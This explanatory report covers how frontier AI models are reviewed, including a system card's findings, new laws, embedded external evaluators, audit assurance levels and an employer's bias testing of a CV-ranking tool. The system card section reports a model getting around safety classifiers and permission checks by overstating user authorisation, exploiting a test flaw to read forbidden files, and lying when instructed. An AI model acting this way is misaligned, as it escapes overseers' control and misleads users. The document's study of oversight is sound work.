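Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. The two products are the same model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. The table shows the main conclusions about severe risks.

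| Area | What Anthropic examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests run by people and automated tests, including RNA design | The model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| Automated AI research | The model's shortcomings beside human researchers, and measures of how far it speeds up research | Low risk |
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The strongest abilities of any model it had released |
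| Influence campaigns | Campaigns aimed at simulated people | Inconclusive |
| Acting against its developer's or users' wishes | An automated audit of behaviour, and monitoring of use inside the company | Low risk of catastrophe, previously "very low" |

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Because the new model was better at hacking, the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests as a precaution. It found no jailbreak of critical severity.

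The test of influence campaigns shows how much these reviews depend on the developer's judgement. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to separate stronger models from weaker ones, and because the targets were simulated. Both reasons are sensible, and the company disclosed them. But Anthropic had chosen both the threshold and the test, and no outsider could require it to find a better test before release.

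The card also includes findings that a company would prefer not to publish. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but at a rate just below that, a service with ten million outputs a day would still produce nearly 1,000 of them daily. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Signs that a developer searched for problems are as valuable here as in a safety case, and this card has several, including the change from "very low" to "low".

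Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also used outside testers' findings in judging risk and deciding whether to launch, but the card's summary presents the conclusions as the company's own ("we judge"). The summary does not name the person who approved the release.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers have generally had to document these models, partly to inform companies that build products on them. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

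Providers can demonstrate compliance through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators took part, if at all. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, applies from January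 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Anthropic keeps a single compliance framework for the rules that apply to it, including California's law and the EU code.

None of this is certification, since these laws don't require any authority to approve a frontier model before its release. General-purpose models also have no notified bodies or CE marking of their own. The EU's rules come closest to an official judgement, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce its risks or withdraw it. SB 53 has no safety certificate, so a provider that advertises a model as "certified safe under SB 53" is wrong.

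The laws also differ in which harms they cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compared them against four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They found that the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms. The California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms.

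### Knowledge on one side, freedom on the other

The case for internal review is that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Anthropic's staff, for example, can examine versions of a model from partway through training, remove the safeguards, and ask the engineer who built a test why it failed. They can also act on a problem within hours. An outsider with ordinary customer access sees only the finished product with its filters on.

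A developer reviewing its own model has already spent heavily on it, and its competitors are about to release theirs, so outsiders are freer to conclude that a release would be a mistake. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas such as deception, offensive hacking and laboratory planning. It describes outside testing as a supplement to its own evaluations.

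Such testing often took place shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, identifies this timing as a weakness. Developers use models internally long before selling them, and some of the worst risks may arise then. Apollo gives the example of a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it. Many risks depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

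Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, although it sells no certificates. The argument is still sound, because testing the final version cannot undo harm that an earlier version has already caused.

Another approach is to have outsiders review the developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this for several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such reviews can affect what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of one section, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026).

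Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the company's internal report. A reviewer with only the developer's report can find a weak argument in it more easily than they can notice a test the developer left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

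METR also compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. This showed that competitors will accept the same examiner, at least for a month-long pilot.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers cannot tell from words such as "reviewed" and "audited" how much an outside reviewer saw. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. They define an audit as a process in which independent experts, given secure access to non-public information, verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

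| Level | Length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, plus logs, decision records and staff interviews | That their samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
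| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, training data and communications about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

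An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Such testing could reveal an obvious danger, but it would miss abilities that only a skilled user can draw out of the model, as well as any system the company did not mention.

At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, and check whether staff followed the release procedure. They could catch a company that published only its favourable results, but probably not one that was hiding a whole training run.

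AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment. For example, auditors would account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the figures. AAL-4 is for situations where each party assumes the other will cheat, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to move to AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

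The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are aspirational because they assume that large investments begin soon, and the cost figures are rough estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. Nobody has yet shown that companies audited at a higher level cause less harm. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they did not check.

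### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

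Six METR employees work as evaluators at Anthropic, which cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, which it pays. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

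METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

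Outside reviewers with access to a company's private material can find differences between what it says in private and in public. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's report, says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that customers could not have made from the public report.

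OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results.
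- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms than Anthropic's. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval and have six weeks from early December to do the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

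Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that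 assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their work, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, METR's position at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, and OpenAI's pilots have some features of AAL-2 in narrow areas. Neither arrangement reaches AAL-3, where auditors may examine anything and the company does not pay them.

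Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote before METR's team started, but the point about authority still applies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR can only publish its findings. Still, a company that expelled its evaluators after promising them access would have to explain why.

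### Correct findings that mislead

Even an honest evaluator with good access can give readers a false impression. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company or system from a finding about one part of it. They describe four ways this happens.

Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume that the developer's other systems are like it. For instance, a favourable audit of Fable 5.1 would not cover Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, or the company's internal helpful-only version.

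Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the auditors examined. The model may be identical, but someone has connected it to a new tool, relaxed a filter or rewritten its instructions.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but carry it out when another program splits the request into twenty innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model reasonably safe to use.

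The last error is to protect the public service well but leave the stored model poorly guarded. A thief who copies the model can then run it without the service's filters.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. That is the right level for someone worried about stolen models or secret training runs, but the employer is interested in a single product, several steps removed from the company that trained the model.

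### From the model to the ranking tool

Suppose the ranking tool runs on Fable 5.1. The employer can learn from the review that the developer looked for severe dangers and published what it found. The review does not show whether the tool ranks applicants fairly, because the developer tested the model rather than the tool, and against different requirements.

The card's section on bias covers political even-handedness, elections and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. That benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering multiple-choice questions, such as which of two people committed a crime when a short story does not say. A model could answer every question correctly and still give lower scores to job applicants who took parental leave, because the benchmark includes nothing like a CV with a career gap.

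The tool provider's instructions also affect how the model behaves. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where its standing instructions include safety guidance. The ranking tool would use the provider's instructions instead. Anthropic also found that the model was more willing than its recent predecessors to lie when instructed to in this way and the harm seemed low. If the provider instructed it to falsely assure rejected applicants that a recruiter had read their applications, it might comply.

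Only the provider knows all of these instructions, and only the employer can observe how its recruiters use the scores, so the developer could not have assessed this use. A deployer could rely on the developer's review of the model for its own use only if the developer had tested nearly the same task, in nearly the same configuration, on similar people.

The weaknesses reported in a system card are more useful to the employer than the reassurances, because the employer can check the tool for the same weaknesses, whereas a good average result may not hold for warehouse jobs in Gdańsk. Anthropic reports that the quality of the model's output varies by language. It also reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives more wrong answers as well as more right ones. An employer that receives applications in Polish and German can test the tool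 in both languages, and can include a few CVs with missing qualifications to see whether the tool invents them.

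## How an organisation assesses an AI tool before adopting it

Declarations of conformity, certificates and system cards come from people who have not seen the employer's vacancies or how its recruiters work. The employer has to examine its vacancies and recruiters' work itself, in a pre-adoption assessment. EU law requires some deployers to carry out specific assessments, but the broader assessment is voluntary and no standard sets its form.

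Governments publish questionnaires for assessing an AI tool before adoption, under names such as "readiness assessment", "impact assessment" and "screening". Many mix questions about readiness with questions about risk. Readiness is whether the organisation could use AI well, which depends on its data, staff, budget and management. Risk concerns whether it should use a particular tool for a particular task, given who might be hurt. For example, an employer with an excellent IT department could be ready to run software that ranks women too low, while a small charity with no technical staff might be unready for a tool that could hardly harm anyone.

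### The task, the people affected and the stakes

Australia's federal government has published some of the most detailed guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) is for public bodies, but a private employer could follow most of it. Officials first describe the problem without mentioning AI, then list ways to solve it without AI, because these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

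If the employer receives 5,000 applications a year and its recruiters spend four minutes on each, they spend about 333 hours a year on them. At €20,000 a year, the ranking tool would cost €60 for each hour saved, even if it saved all 333. If half the applicants for warehouse jobs lack the required forklift licence, a yes/no question on the application form would save much of the time at almost no cost.

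The employer also needs to know how good its present method is. It could give the same 50 applications to two recruiters separately and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the applications, a tool that disagrees with one recruiter equally often may be no worse than a second recruiter.

The employer then lists the people affected and how an error would harm them. Recruiters will notice if the tool ranks a weak applicant too high, because the employer wastes an interview. If it ranks a strong applicant too low, that person loses the chance of a job and probably nobody will notice, including the applicant, so the employer has to look for this kind of error deliberately. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests holding a workshop with a varied group of people to identify who might be affected. For example, a recruiter who has returned from parental leave may be the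 first to think of career gaps.

The amount of further work should depend on the stakes. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions*, a voluntary aid for businesses, has seven unscored questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the use may need stricter controls. Some American hospitals sort proposals in a similar way. In *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, the head of IT at University Hospitals in Cleveland told Becker's Hospital Review that the organisation would create several tiers of approval so that low-risk uses can proceed quickly.

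For a fuller rating, officials using the Australian tool estimate the likelihood and consequence of each type of risk. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, the highest single rating becomes the overall rating. If the employer rated discrimination as high and every other risk as low, the overall rating would be high, whereas an average would have hidden the discrimination risk.

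These ratings apply to each use of the software, so the amount of scrutiny it needs can vary widely. If the employer used it only to send Polish applications to Polish-speaking recruiters, a page of notes might be enough, but using it to rank applicants needs a proper trial.

### Data and the provider's evidence

Before the trial, the employer should find out what data the tool takes in and where it goes. CVs can contain photographs, dates of birth, details of illness and trade union membership. The provider may pass them to the developer of the underlying model, store them outside the EU or use them to improve its product. The employer also needs to know who can read them, when the provider will delete them and whether the tool works without the more sensitive parts. The same questions apply to a trial on old applications, because those applicants sent their CVs to get a job and may not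 expect the employer to test software with them.

The employer also asks the provider for the instructions for use, the test results and pass marks, results for different groups and languages, and the version tested. It checks separately whether those results apply to it. Providers may refuse some of these requests. Some respondents to a UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consultation on a self-assessment tool said that organisations buying AI often cannot see a vendor's training data or internal processes (DSIT, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, 2026). The employer should record a refusal as "not supplied" so that whoever makes the decision can see the gap.

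### Trying the tool on local cases

The organisation needs to write down the pass marks before anyone sees the trial's results. Otherwise the recruiters who like the tool can decide that whatever it achieved was good enough. The applications used in the trial should resemble future ones in language and type of job. Some recruiters should judge them without seeing the tool's ranking, and should read a random sample of the low-ranked ones, because that is where errors go unnoticed.

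The employer should also time the whole task, including checking the tool's output. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that perceived workload, measured efficiency and safety did not consistently improve together. Output that was good on average could still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. If each ranking saves recruiters four minutes but takes three to check, the tool saves them only 83 hours a year.

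Suppose the employer runs the tool on 400 past applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The tool shortlists 30 of the men (15%) and 21 of the women (10.5%). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70.

This is below 0.80, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. EU law does not use this threshold, but employers often borrow it because it is simple.

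The numbers are small, however. Three more women on the shortlist would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. For a ratio of two rates, the usual method works with the logarithm, whose standard error is

√(1/21 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200) ≈ 0.266

The natural logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.357. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.266 gives −0.879 and 0.165, which convert back to ratios of about 0.42 and 1.18. The result is compatible with a tool that shortlists women at less than half the men's rate, or one that slightly favours women. If the tool's true shortlisting rates for men and women were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 18% of such trials.

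The employer can conclude that the trial has not settled whether the tool discriminates against women. It cannot report that the tool passed because the difference was "not statistically significant", since a trial this small would often miss a serious difference. The best single estimate is still 0.70, which is a good reason to investigate before relying on the ranking.

A cheap next step is to separate the types of job. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of applicants for office jobs, whatever their sex. If 100 of the men but only 10 of the women applied for warehouse jobs, the result would be:

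| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Office jobs | 10 of 100 | 19 of 190 |
| Total | 30 of 200 | 21 of 200 |

These are the totals from the trial, even though the tool treated men and women alike in both types of job. An acceptable overall ratio can also hide a poor one for a particular job.

The employer can also change the applicant's apparent sex and nothing else in the application. This needs fewer applications because each one is compared with an altered copy of itself. In Polish, changing the first name is not enough, since many surnames and all past-tense verbs also reveal the writer's sex. If none of the 400 applications moved on or off the shortlist, the 3/*n* rule from safety assurance would put the rate of such changes below about 0.75% for similar applications. But this test would not detect a tool that marks down career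 gaps, which are more common among mothers.

Recruiters should then read the applications near the cut-off without seeing the scores or the applicants' names. If they would have shortlisted several of the women the tool left out, the employer can show those cases to the provider. The employer should also calculate the ratio for its recruiters' original decisions on the same 400 applications. If that ratio was also about 0.70, the tool may be reproducing an old problem that the employer needs to deal with whether or not it adopts the tool.

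Finally, the employer needs more data. If the true rates are 15% and 10.5%, it would need about 860 men and 860 women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the tool is acceptable takes even more data. If the tool shortlists both groups at about 13%, the interval would typically lie entirely above 0.80 only with more than 1,000 applicants in each group. A small employer may never receive that many, so it must rely more on the altered applications and on the provider's results from other customers.

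Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If the employer makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, and no real differences exist, it still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. It should decide beforehand which comparisons matter most and treat any differences in the others as reasons to investigate further.

### Oversight, and a decision someone signs

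If the employer is still interested, it has to decide who will oversee the tool. The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes the person who can switch a system off in normal operation from the person who must step in to prevent harm, and suggests giving such roles to several people where possible. The head of recruitment might own the tool, while any senior recruiter could suspend its use for a particular vacancy.

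An organisation can't easily stop using an AI tool if nobody can do the work without it. If an employer has halved its recruitment team, for example, switching off its applicant-ranking tool in a busy week would leave hundreds of applications unread. The employer should keep enough trained staff and a written manual procedure, and sign a contract it can end.

Recruiters' habits can also make the tool more influential than the employer intended. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK Government, deals with the unintended consequences of how well-intentioned people interact with AI. For example, recruiters may promise to read every application but, by the third month, read only the ten highest-ranked. The employer could check the system's records for how many low-ranked applications recruiters opened.

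The assessment ends with a decision to go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or refuse. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an official who finds any risk above low must carry out a full assessment, reduce the scope until the risk is low, or drop the proposal. A second official reviews the recommendation.

After the 400-application trial, the employer's record might read as follows:

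- **Use:** ranking applications for warehouse and office jobs in Gdańsk, with the version tested in the trial.
- **Decision:** go ahead with conditions, under a six-month trial licence.
- **Conditions:** the tool ranks new applications in the background. Recruiters make their decisions without seeing the rankings.
- **Evidence:** the trial data, the altered applications, the recruiters' blind readings, and a list of what the provider did not supply.
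- **Open question:** whether the tool shortlists women less often than comparable men.
- **Owner:** the head of recruitment, by name.
- **Stop if:** the provider changes the model without notice, or sends applicants' data anywhere the contract does not allow.
- **Review:** 15 July 2027, or earlier if the tool or its use changes.

At 5,000 applications a year, six months would bring in about 2,500. If half came from women, that would be enough for the comparisons above, and the rankings would not affect any applicant in the meantime. Rejecting the tool would also be reasonable, particularly if the form question about forklift licences had already solved most of the problem.

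Such a record can establish whether the tool suits the task at this employer. It can also identify likely harms to local applicants, name the person who is accountable for the tool, and record the reasons for the decision so that others can examine them later.

An organisation's own assessment cannot establish that the tool is safe in general, since its results on 400 applications in Gdańsk are little guide to how it would rank surgeons in Lyon. The assessment also doesn't show that the tool complies with the law. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that its AI impact assessment tool is neither legal advice nor an authorisation to use AI. According to *About the AI impact assessment tool*, a draft went to 21 volunteer agencies in 2024 as the "Pilot AI assurance framework", and the Digital Transformation Agency later removed "assurance" from the name to better reflect the tool's scope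 and purpose.

The result is also not independent, because the employer is a second party to the software and a first party to its own hiring procedure. If the provider later advertised its product as "assessed by" this employer, other buyers should give the claim little weight.

### Comparing the published questionnaires

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI readiness checklist for sponsors, managers and practitioners* has 62 items across five stages, from before a small-scale experiment to after full deployment. Most concern readiness, such as whether the organisation has enough funding and good enough data. A few concern the choice itself, including whether AI is the right solution. The checklist does not produce a score. Its best feature is that managers check before the experiment that they have defined success criteria, and check afterwards whether the experiment met them.

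NHS England and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned a project on readiness for AI in health and social care. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* describes two kinds of readiness. Decision-making readiness is the ability to make an informed choice about a particular technology, based on its likely benefits and harms in the local setting. Implementation readiness is the ability to put the chosen technology into practice safely. Decision-making readiness includes much of what this section has called risk, so a care provider could have it and still decide against the tool.

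The University of Birmingham's AI Readiness Checklist project has produced a framework for deciding whether to adopt an AI tool and a checklist for implementing it. The framework groups harms into external, financial, operational, workforce and service outcomes, and sets out controls such as staff skills and monitoring. An organisation uses the checklist to identify the harms a tool could cause, map its existing controls and look for gaps. The project team was still testing both with a national survey in May 2026, and the project is due to end on 31 December 2026.

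Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which anyone may reuse. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about safeguards carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final percentage places the project in one of four levels, which determines what further measures the department must take.

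In this system, a single safeguard point can change a project's impact level. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III ("high impact"). With 61 safeguard points, it stays at Level III, because 61 is just under 80% of the maximum of 77. With 62, its risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The total therefore looks more precise than the judgements it is based on.

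Officials using the Canadian tool select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, whereas those using the Australian tool choose the higher rating when they are uncertain about a risk. A Canadian department that has not found out what personal data a bought-in system uses could therefore get a lower score than one that has, although it must complete the questionnaire again before launch and may find out by then. The Australian rule is safer for an employer dealing with a secretive provider, because missing information leads to more scrutiny.

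| Questionnaire | Mainly about | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency readiness checklist | Readiness | 62 items at five stages | No score |
| Digital Transformation Agency impact assessment | Risk of a particular use | 12 sections | Highest risk rating counts; uncertainty raises it |
| NHS readiness project | Readiness for a particular tool, including its harms | Harms matched with controls | Gaps to close |
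| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assessment | Risk of an automated decision | 106 scored questions | One of four levels; unknown answers score lowest |

Maturity scores rate the organisation as a whole. *Adaptability and Innovation Culture*, from the UK's environment department (Defra), runs from level −1, where an organisation discourages experiments with AI, to level 5, where constant experimentation is part of its identity. The *Health AI Readiness Assessment*, from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), takes about ten minutes. Users answer four questions in each of seven areas and receive a report on how to reach the next level.

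These scores can help a manager plan training or budgets, but they are a poor basis for choosing a tool. An employer moves up Defra's scale by making experiments with AI a more formal and routine part of its work. It could earn credit for testing the ranking software carefully and learning from a failed trial, but its score would be the same whichever tool it was considering. A high score for culture also cannot make up for a bad trial result.

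The British government's AI Management Essentials tool was a self-assessment of an organisation's processes and did not evaluate AI products. After a consultation that drew 65 responses, DSIT announced in February 2026 that it would not publish the tool. The tool was meant to serve organisations of every size and role with the same questions, and the department now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. In September, DSIT published the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a workbook for teams that design, buy or run particular AI products, which is closer to what the employer needs. *Purpose of the Toolkit*, from the government's central digital office (CDDO), describes an early version that included questions to uncover risks in a specific system and a record of what the team would do about them.

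### How often organisations test locally

American hospitals have a strong reason to check AI tools, but hundreds of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers later compared the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts for one patient at a time, so they could not easily have noticed this pattern, and recruiters who see one shortlist at a time have the same difficulty.

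Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. The 2024 survey ran from April to September and had a response rate of 51%. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the results were:

| Check | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 |
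|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | Not in the survey |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same 2024 survey with a slightly larger group of hospitals and looks specifically at local data. Of these hospitals, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. Nearly a third (32.6%) did not carry out any of the three checks on most of their models, and 46.7% carried out all three.

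These figures probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their AI tools. One person, usually the head of IT, answered for the whole hospital, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick check. Of these respondents, 15% could not answer the question about accuracy and 21% could not answer the one about bias. The researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals that did not respond, but those hospitals may also be less diligent in ways that weighting cannot correct.

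In the 2023 survey, hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, according to the University of Minnesota, whose researchers led a study of the survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals predicting risks for inpatients were more likely to test locally than those using models for outpatient follow-up. Employers have less practice than hospitals in measuring outcomes and get less feedback from the people they turn away, so they may well test less often.

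Adoption may also be growing faster than these checks. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. It has no newer figures on testing. In the 2024 data, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with thorough local evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Testing may have made these hospitals more cautious, or they may have tested more because they were already cautious.

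### Is it just box-ticking?

An organisation can complete any of these questionnaires without learning anything about the tool, because the person filling in the form often wants the tool, knows which answers lead to approval and has no one to contradict them. Respondents to the British consultation told DSIT that if suppliers to government had to complete its self-assessment, someone would need to audit the answers.

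New South Wales in Australia has tried to remove some of its agencies' discretion. Agencies answer 16 questions, and the framework then sets the risk level and required follow-up, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. Agencies must send high-risk systems to a review committee. This prevents an agency from admitting to a serious risk and then deciding to do nothing about it. But the agency still supplies the answers, so an official who wants a quick approval can understate the risk.

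An assessment is more likely to be worth the effort if the assessor can reject the tool, which depends partly on timing. The Australian Government recommends screening before a business prepares a business case or commits money. Once an organisation has signed a three-year contract and announced the savings, it has a reason to explain away a bad trial result. The person who approves the assessment should not be the one who promised those savings. An organisation can also check its past assessments. If it has assessed 40 tools and never refused one or changed its plans, the assessments are probably a formality.

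The assessor should also attach evidence to the answers. Someone who has checked only a dozen CVs could answer "yes" to "Have you tested for bias?" If the form requires the trial data and the calculation, a colleague can see that 51 shortlisted applicants are too few to establish whether the tool is biased. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* calls for "evidence rather than assertion" at each stage and warns teams not to treat pilot results as proof that a system is ready for live use. Canada's federal departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can challenge them too.

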